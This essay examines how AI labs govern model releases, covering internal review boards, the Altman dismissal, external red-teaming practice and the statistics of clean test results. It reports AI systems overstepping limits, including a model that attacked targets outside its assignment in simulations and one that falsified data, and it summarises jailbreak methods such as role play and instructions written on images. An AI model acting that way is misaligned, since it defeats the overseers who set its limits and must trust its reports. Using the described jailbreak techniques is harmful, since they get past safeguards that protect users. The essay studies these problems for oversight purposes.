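Gennai gave a different account in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders. The committee then approved a limited experimental launch. She had told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

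The two accounts conflict over whether Gennai softened the risks, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without the document. They conflict less over the recommendation. Gennai explained in her reply why it did not belong in the evaluation, which is consistent with her having removed it. If she did, the committee may have read a long list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it thought Bard wasn't ready.

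There is a reasonable case for separating the two jobs, since reviewers look for hazards while the committee must also weigh benefits and how much a limited launch would reduce the danger. But the committee could weigh these with the reviewers' recommendation in front of it. Removing the recommendation saves senior people from explaining why they overruled their own experts.

The review may still have affected how Google released Bard. Google called Bard an experiment and described the launch as cautious and limited. The public evidence doesn't show whether the reviewers' concerns led to those limits or Google had already planned them. 9to5Google relays a Bloomberg report that Google told its ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google replied that it was continuing to invest in those teams.

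### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board for release decisions, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products, and they applied the process to GPT-4.

Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval, according to reports based on insiders' accounts. Madhyamam, summarizing an investigation by the New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that it had used GPT-4 in India, but confirmed it after the New Yorker's investigation. The claim that the board had not approved the test still rests on the insiders' accounts.

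Around this time, some users in India had a bad experience with a Microsoft chatbot. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told a user "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, and it is uncertain whether GPT-4 produced it. Still, a pre-release review is meant to catch this sort of behavior.

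The joint board's powers made little difference here because Microsoft apparently went ahead without its approval. A review body shared by two companies relies on both to submit their plans, and either company can bypass it if it already has a working copy of the model. The board would have needed an independent way to find out about the release, or a technical lock to stop Microsoft from serving the model to users before approval.

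Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was reinstated within days.

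The directors complained largely that they were not given notice or accurate information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning the board. Fortune (2024) reports that she also accused Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right about ChatGPT, the directors had no chance to stop or change its release.

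One of the more specific accusations concerns the joint board with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, summarizing an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved one. This shows why directors need a second source, since anyone with access to the record of approvals could have corrected the number.

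In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner said that the reason for Altman's dismissal was a lack of trust, not AI safety. By her account, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, also defended Altman by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which rejected the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace him.

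These statements don't refute the complaint about information. Directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety processes may never find a specific hazard to act on. They are left with a general suspicion, which is much harder to explain to employees and investors.

The directors had a majority but lacked support outside the boardroom. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports Toner's claim that executives had privately told the board they could not trust Altman, and that some later tried to minimize what they had said. But the directors also gave the public very little explanation at the time. If they had given a documented account of the wrong numbers and the missing warnings, they might have kept more of the staff on their side. That is hard to know, because employees had other reasons to want Altman back, including the value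 of their shares.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI has since made its safety oversight more independent of its chief executive, Sam Altman, at least on paper. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* describes how the company removed him from its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and gave the committee the power to delay a release until it was satisfied on safety.

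It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether this has changed a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the committee might have insisted on the decision, agreed with it or only heard about it. Outsiders would need the committee's minutes or a statement from a member to credit it with the decision.

The same difficulty applies even more to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors it elects might ask for more tests or tighter limits on access. If they did, a model would come out a few weeks later than planned. The public would notice the delay only if it knew the planned date, and even then would have no reason to connect it with the trust.

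Reviewers can also be told about a release in advance and still not have time to object. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the team responsible for testing it knew that the schedule would be tight. According to an OpenAI representative quoted by the Sun Journal, the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. It also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

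The fallback was a good idea because it gave reviewers an alternative to blocking the launch. Executives are more likely to accept a slightly weaker product than none. But reviewers who get the final model shortly before launch will mostly find problems that show up quickly, and the pressure to finish on time remains.

### Changing the rule that a board applies

Even if a board meets all four conditions, the company may be able to rewrite the rule the board uses to judge releases. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

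If Anthropic's directors learned that a model under development was dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate, they could have cited the old pledge to insist on a pause. Under the new one, managers can answer that a competitor is close behind, and the policy then doesn't support a pause, even if the directors apply it faithfully. The directors will also probably depend on management to judge how far along competitors are.

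Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If it stops while less careful companies continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. A pledge the company would break under pressure is also worth less than a weaker one it will keep. Since Anthropic publishes the policy, outsiders could see and criticize what it had changed.

Competitors are close behind most of the time, so the exception could cover nearly every case in which a pause would hurt the company. A company may also discover flaws in its rule just as the rule starts to constrain it. Requiring approval for changes from someone outside management could reduce this risk, preferably before anyone knows which model the changes will affect. In earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the board of directors approved changes after consulting the trust. This offers some protection, but it leaves the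 decision to people who share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

OpenAI's committee is less exposed to this problem, at least formally, because its power to halt a release does not depend on the Preparedness Framework. Weakening the framework would only remove a public standard the committee could cite when it objected.

### What ethics staff have told researchers

Boards depend on people lower in the company to notice problems and report them. Three interview studies describe what that work is like, but they cover ethics staff at technology companies generally and do not count how many releases anyone stopped.

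For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", who coordinate ethics work across Silicon Valley companies. They found that three common beliefs limited this work: that talented engineers can sort out ethical problems by themselves, that every problem has a technical fix, and that a company can only be as ethical as the market allows. An ethics owner can push for a better checklist without challenging these beliefs, but will struggle to argue that the company should not build a product.

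For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations on four continents. Companies most commonly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad press. Motivated individuals did much of the responsible AI work, and companies often had no good way to measure or reward it. Some interviewees described more systematic reviews starting to appear.

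*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the obstacles, based on interviews with 25 people working on AI ethics. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches and numerical targets. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern could also put their careers at risk, particularly if they came from marginalized groups.

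These samples are small, and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to be interviewed. The interviewees also could not always know why managers made a decision. But the studies agree with each other and suggest a weakness that can't be seen in a board's charter. If an engineer expects to suffer for reporting a flaw, the board may never learn about it, even if its members have broad rights to information.

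### Ethics washing and quiet influence

Critics go further and argue that many of these bodies exist mainly for show. The accusation of ethics washing is often made loosely, but one can set it out as an argument:

1. A company benefits from looking careful, whether or not its ethics board changes anything.
2. A board that did change products would cost the company money.
3. The company decides how much power the board has and whether it continues to exist.
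4. Companies will therefore tend to create boards that look good and change little.
5. Lawmakers who see companies policing themselves will feel less need to act, so such a board can be worse for the public than no board.

The third premise is the strongest. Google closed its council with a note on a blog, and Axon replaced its board with one led by an executive. The second is true of only some advice, because preventing a harmful product can save a company from lawsuits. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who was on Google's council, said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she did not believe Google wanted its advisers only as "a poster on a wall", because companies worry about liability. That worry gives them more reason to listen to advice about harms they might have to pay for than about other harms.

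The fourth step also depends on a company being able to look careful without being careful. This is easy while board members stay quiet, but when nine respected experts resign in public, the company looks worse than if it had never appointed them. A company that only wants publicity therefore takes a risk by appointing people who are willing to leave, and would do better to pick people who depend on it or want to keep the position.

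Axon's board is evidence against the idea that ethics boards make lawmakers complacent. Its members pushed for legislation on license plate readers and saw it as part of their purpose to inform legislators about products in development. Yet several people close to the board thought it was a poor substitute for law. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Some civil rights advocates had refused to join, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

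Those agreements also best support the main reply to the critics, that boards often have influence outsiders cannot see. Members of Axon's board could discuss a technology once the company had made it public, but had to keep what they knew confidential if it never went into production. If the board talked Axon out of a terrible product at an early stage, its members could not say so. The public record of ethics boards is therefore biased towards failures such as the drones, which became widely known.

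A board that quietly prevents five bad products looks the same from outside as a board that does nothing. So the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that boards have none, but outsiders also can't tell whether a particular board has one. A company that wants credit for its board's work could publish how often the board objected and what happened next, leaving out the commercial details.

There is slightly more evidence for Axon. In their resignation statement, the nine members credited the board with persuading the company to withdraw a new software tool for collecting social media data and to keep face recognition out of its products. They may have overestimated their influence, but they were denouncing Axon in the same statement and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

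## How an external red-team exercise is organised

Companies ask outsiders to supply some of the evidence used to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has run external red-team exercises for its major releases since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company does this. Because it is OpenAI's own account, it is better evidence of the procedure than of how well the procedure works. Each step limits what the testers can find, and several steps come before anyone types a prompt.

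### Choosing the threats

An exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the harm to look for, how it might arise, and who might cause or suffer it. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know how the company built the model. For GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people.

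Outside experts can add to the list of risks to test, but the company chooses which experts to invite based largely on its first version of that list. If nobody at the company suspects that a model could help with insurance fraud, the company is unlikely to recruit a fraud investigator.

CSET compares the choice to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A bank that fears burglars will give the testers rope and lockpicks, while one that fears con artists will give them staff files. A test with lockpicks doesn't show whether a con artist could deceive a cashier, so a bank that tests for the wrong threat may feel safe when it isn't.

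### Choosing the people

OpenAI varies its teams by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. Language can greatly affect the results. According to *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by the Singapore regulator IMDA, participants needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get a model to reveal protected information in English. In Khmer, the model revealed it as soon as they asked whether it knew any special words. A team that worked only in English would have judged the model fairly robust.

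Microsoft's internal red team got a more reassuring result when it tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). The models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though Microsoft had done the post-training only in English. But all four languages have plenty of text to train on, and the team did not claim the result would hold for others.

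Testers also need enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Most people can spot a racial slur, but few can tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible wrong one, and Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgements to get harder as models improve. Those who can make them often have research or business interests in AI, so early access gives them a head start over their competitors. The work can be unpleasant, since testers have to think like abusers and read what the model produces.

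### Choosing the version

The company then decides which checkpoint the testers get and which safeguards surround it. The table condenses the trade-offs that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model might do if nothing held it back | How well the safeguards work, and some abilities that appear only after post-training |
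| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's trained refusals hold | Protections that the company has yet to add |
| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether filters and refusals work together | How the company detects abuse and responds to it |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement | The chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |

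OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, lists cyber safeguards such as a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and trust-based access. Someone who tested only the model would learn nothing about these safeguards.

Safeguards can also change after the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

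### Writing instructions and providing tools

Open-ended instructions let testers follow hunches, which is useful when looking for unfamiliar risks. Structured instructions name the areas and threats to test. This makes findings easier to compare, but gives testers less reason to pursue something odd they notice elsewhere.

The interface also affects what testers can do. Through an API, they can send prompts in bulk with a script, while in the ordinary product they see what customers will see. OpenAI has also built feedback pages that show several answers to one prompt side by side, which speeds up comparison but steers testers towards narrower tasks.

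Testers who are short of time tend to choose easy attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes an exercise in which some participants kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it readily. They had little incentive to spend time on a difficult attack that might fail.

Ready-made testing software has its developer's assumptions built in. CSET reviewed 23 tools for red-teaming and related testing, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. More than half of the testing tools used another AI system to judge whether an answer was harmful. None had built-in support for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. Testers who can code can avoid some of these limitations by writing their own tests, but everyone else has to accept the developer's threat model.

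### Turning findings into fixes and tests

OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompts and answers, the type of harm and how serious it seems, and often to explain that rating. Staff then check the examples against the company's policies. If no policy covers an example, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. OpenAI therefore decides whether something a tester reports as harmful counts as a flaw.

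While testing GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI would have had little reason to test for this before the discovery. It then added protections and built a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

Companies can also use prompts from a human exercise as the basis for a much larger automated one. After testers of DALL-E 3 had found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes requests for DALL-E 3 had refused the bad prompts or adequately reworded them. This is far cheaper than hiring the testers again. But the new prompts are variations on what people had already found, and because GPT-4 both writes the prompts and judges the results, it could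 miss the same problems in both steps.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression testing, or rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company compared the model with its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming. These tests can show that old weaknesses are still fixed, but someone has to keep looking for new ones.

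### Who does the testing

**Subject experts** contribute knowledge that the company lacks. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. Such experts may know little about attacking AI systems, so they are often better at judging a model's answers than at getting past its refusals.

Specialist evaluators are organisations that focus on testing AI models. METR concentrates on what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio on biological risks. Much of their work is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not readily show. Irregular, another specialist, recently tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result measures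 the model's hacking ability, but not whether its safeguards would stop a customer from using that ability.

Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests, but Futurum did not find the outside testing reassuring overall.

**Government institutes** do similar work with public funding. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests by the UK institute on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack practice. Futurum says the same institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulations, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI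 to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the center's staff used that access to understand how the system was built, then attacked the released product and found new vulnerabilities.

**Bounty programmes** pay only for successful attacks, and they attract people the company would never have thought to invite. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 in April 2026 to the first person to find a true universal jailbreak. Entrants had to keep their prompts and findings confidential. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports on a live bug bounty for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Prize contests work similarly. Gray Swan, which ran one for AI agents with the UK institute, reports that entrants got every model to show every behaviour on the list many times.

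A bounty rewards only the results its rules specify. If it pays for universal jailbreaks, testers have no financial reason to report that the model gives poor advice to a grieving teenager.

**Automated attackers** are AI systems that write prompts, read the answers and try again. OpenAI, for example, ran new rounds against GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers. Automated attackers can try far more attacks than people can, but they need some way to recognise when an attack has succeeded. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* points out that classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text will recognise only certain kinds of offence.

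### The public exercise at DEF CON

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post, calls the August 2023 DEF CON contest the first public assessment of its kind. KQED reports that the organisers wanted to open the kind of testing companies do internally to people with different backgrounds and ways of speaking.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants over two and a half days. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. There were 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to invent a law. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations that they thought had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702 of them, or about 42%. (The slides themselves give 45.39%, which does not match their own counts.)

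Some failures were easy to produce. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. These are shares of the attempts that people chose to submit, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

The most useful finding may have been that successful attacks looked ordinary. A summary by the organisers, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), reports that role play and requests for stories worked well. So did speaking with authority on a subject, which could lead a model to agree with something false. People also do these things innocently, so they may get a wrong answer without intending an attack.

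The format also shaped which challenges people worked on, and the most popular were not necessarily the most important. Participants had 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, and 191 about whether a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. The credit card puzzle had a clear answer, while the others took more care to set up and prove.

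Comparing the models was difficult too. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, and the organisers did not label the data by company. The contest was therefore more useful for finding weaknesses that language models shared than for ranking the models.

A later DEF CON contest was more demanding. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, which summarises what a model should and should not do. This is closer to what a company needs, because a single bad answer may be a fluke, whereas a gap in the documentation can mislead everyone who relies on it.

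### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's red team, set up in 2018, is internal but has more experience than most. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, several of which count against the popular view of red-teaming as ingenious hacking.

Testers are advised to start from a possible harm and work backwards to how someone might cause it. The same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps write stories. The model's abilities also matter, since there is little point in attacking a small model with coded messages that it cannot decode.

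Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, or better. One model that handled text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on a picture. In another operation, testers found a conventional security flaw that they would have missed if they had tested only the AI model. A video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so an attacker could upload a malicious file and reach internal resources.

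The team considers benchmarks useful but unable to measure harms that nobody has defined yet. It explored one such harm by connecting a jailbroken language model to speech software, which produced a working system for automated scam calls. The team also stresses that testers should not always act as attackers. In one operation, testers posed as people in distress. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender. They sent each of these prompts 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because one stereotyped picture would have shown little about the pattern.

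These harms are hard to measure, partly because people disagree about them and partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT runs attacks at scale, so testers can estimate how often a failure occurs. The team still wants people to set priorities and experts to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

The last lesson is that the work never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Safety training can make such a prompt harder to find but does not rule it out. They suggest borrowing a more modest goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Microsoft alternated between attacking and fixing its Phi-3 models over several rounds.

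That goal makes sense for thieves, who have a budget. It fits less well with someone who wants to cause mass casualties and doesn't care about the cost, or with users who run into harm by accident.

### What a comparison of six exercises found

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared six publicly described exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. Some organisers had a specific question, such as whether a model threatened national security, while others just told people to look for harmful behaviour.

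Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could only use an API. Experts had looser limits, and two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. The experts examined some risks in more depth, but by choosing the experts, the organisers also chose which risks would get attention.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks, while others withheld details that might help attackers. Nobody reported the full cost, although the researchers thought disclosing it would have been fairly safe and would have helped anyone planning an independent exercise. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Descriptions of the fixes were often too vague for outsiders to judge whether they had worked.

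The researchers also surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms they thought everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. They argued that the second kind deserved more attention. But they classed bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm because the information is easy to find elsewhere. Plenty of people would still want a company to test for that.

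Six cases are too few to give reliable rates, and the researchers knew that companies may do more in private than they publish. The cases are also several years old. Still, the comparison is good evidence that two companies could both truthfully say they had red-teamed a model after doing very different amounts of work.

### The case for red-teaming

The best reason to red-team is that it finds things nobody planned to measure, because a person, unlike a benchmark, can follow up a strange answer. In all six exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

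Outsiders are especially helpful because they know different things. Red teamers testing DALL-E found that they could get sexual images by describing things that looked similar, which Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms". A list of forbidden words would not have caught these prompts, and a fixed test might not have included them. OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system.

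Red-teaming is expensive, and it samples the possible failures unevenly. But a company about to release a new kind of product cannot write a complete set of tests, because it does not yet know how the product fails. Some early red-teaming is probably the best way to find out which tests it needs.

### The dispute over the term

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that a typical exercise consists of gathering critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to provoke bad behaviour and analysing the results. Participants mostly provoked bad behaviour by typing prompts or automating them. Practitioners who had done red-teaming in other fields often complained that calling this "red-teaming" ignored what those fields had learned about how organisations fail. Some critics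 also object that the term now covers so many activities that it has become meaningless.

Majumdar and colleagues want to restore the wider practice of red teaming, with teams involved from a system's conception to its retirement. At the start, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Later it would examine the data, how people use the product and the company's oversight.

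*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* accepts that the term "red-teaming" can usefully group many ways of looking for harm. Broad terms are often harmless when people record what they did, as doctors do after a "medical examination", but they cause problems when a rule or a reassurance relies on the word alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws, but did not specify who should test, for how long or with what access. A company could have argued that an afternoon with volunteers met that definition.

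A stricter definition would help regulators, but it might also exclude useful work, such as a doctor noticing bad medical advice without using any adversarial technique. Making companies describe each exercise would be easier. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for them to answer, covering which version the team tested, which threats it considered, who took part, what resources they had, what would have counted as success and who is responsible for the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who do this work for a company, also want teams to report their methods and findings in more standard ways.

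## What a found failure and a clean result each prove

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET. If a red teamer gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent, and the same prompt works again the next day, the company knows that this version of the model, with these safeguards, can fail in this way. If a thousand red teamers try without success, the company still doesn't know that the model can't give such instructions, because a prompt that none of them tried might work.

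A found failure doesn't show how often the model fails or whether its answer would help anyone do harm. Testers can also be wrong about a failure, as participants often were at DEF CON, so someone should repeat and check it before the company draws conclusions.

A clean result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. Someone who looks round a room and sees no elephant has excellent grounds for thinking there isn't one, but could easily have missed a flea. For a set of test prompts, one can calculate the likelihood of finding a failure.

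### How much a clean result rules out

Let *p* again be the true rate of harmful answers, this time for prompts drawn at random from a pool. Each prompt then passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the company draws *n* prompts independently, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability that they all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts would complete the test without a harmful response only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about 95% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 is still too high for the harm in question, passing that last model is a false certification, meaning that the company accepts a system whose true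 rate of harm is above the acceptable level.

Statisticians also run the calculation backwards, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the harm rate with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

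The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the model before the test.

A company with 520 clean results can therefore claim a rate below 0.57% for that pool of prompts. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight public test suites. The largest had 2,100 prompts, enough to claim a rate below 1 in 701 if every result were clean. Companies already have the numbers they need to publish such bounds. But in a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials.

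### From a rate to a number of harms

If users send ten million requests of the kind the company tested, the model would give about 57,000 harmful answers at the upper bound of 0.57%, and 1,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The clean result is consistent with either number, and also with no harmful answers at all. To show with 95% confidence that ten million requests would lead to no more than one harmful answer on average, the company would need about 30 million clean trials.

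A thousand insults among ten million answers may be tolerable. With instructions for a weapon, the worry is that one determined person keeps trying until they get one good answer. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, this is 1% after 100 tries, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000, which someone can easily reach with a script. So it helps if the company can spot repeated attempts and ban the account, though the attacker can open another one.

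Some prompts are much more likely than others to expose a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any jailbreak, and drew 10,000 answers to each question. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74.0% of them drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 answers. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but only 63.9% over 10,000, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the two models.

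Another language model judged these answers, and its mistakes matter more than usual because there were so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag a completely safe question 63% of the time. This judge probably made false flags less often than that, at least for some models, because it flagged only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B.

OpenAI has found harmful answers from models with clean test results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's tests with later ChatGPT traffic. For extremist content, the tests showed 0.0% unsafe answers for all four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even though they used prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In actual use, the rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. The highest rate, for GPT-5.4,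 equals 460 harmful answers in ten million and was more than five times the rate for GPT-5.2. The tests missed this increase. An automated grader labelled the traffic, so some of these cases may be false alarms.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, uses likelihood ratios to work out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is a preprint. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but that makes the figures easy to check.

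Kaur compares a risky model, which has harm rate *p*, with an acceptable one, which has half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the risky model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model:

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is risky are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. The table shows how a clean result on 520 prompts changes the belief of someone who started out 50% sure that the model is risky.

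| Harm rate of the risky model | Λ after 520 clean prompts | New probability that the model is risky | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | just under 50% | 460,514 |

The evidential ceiling is the most that any one result could shift belief within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence that the model is acceptable, so Λ sets the ceiling for evidence of safety. Presenting the same results differently cannot raise it. A company could also count milder failures, which are more common and easier to measure, but it would then have to show that they predict severe ones.

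Suppose the company can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the risky model's rate is below about 1 in 22,000, a clean result cannot cut the odds tenfold, and if the rate is below about 1 in 72,000, it cannot halve them. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks companies should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

These limits depend on Kaur's assumptions. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and a million independent trials would lower both limits tenfold. Comparing the risky model with a harmless one, instead of one half as bad, would roughly halve the number of prompts needed. But neither change would make 520 prompts informative about a harm that occurs once in a million requests.

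How big a shift the company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay should want the odds of a risky model to fall a hundredfold before allowing the release. That takes 915 clean prompts if the risky rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

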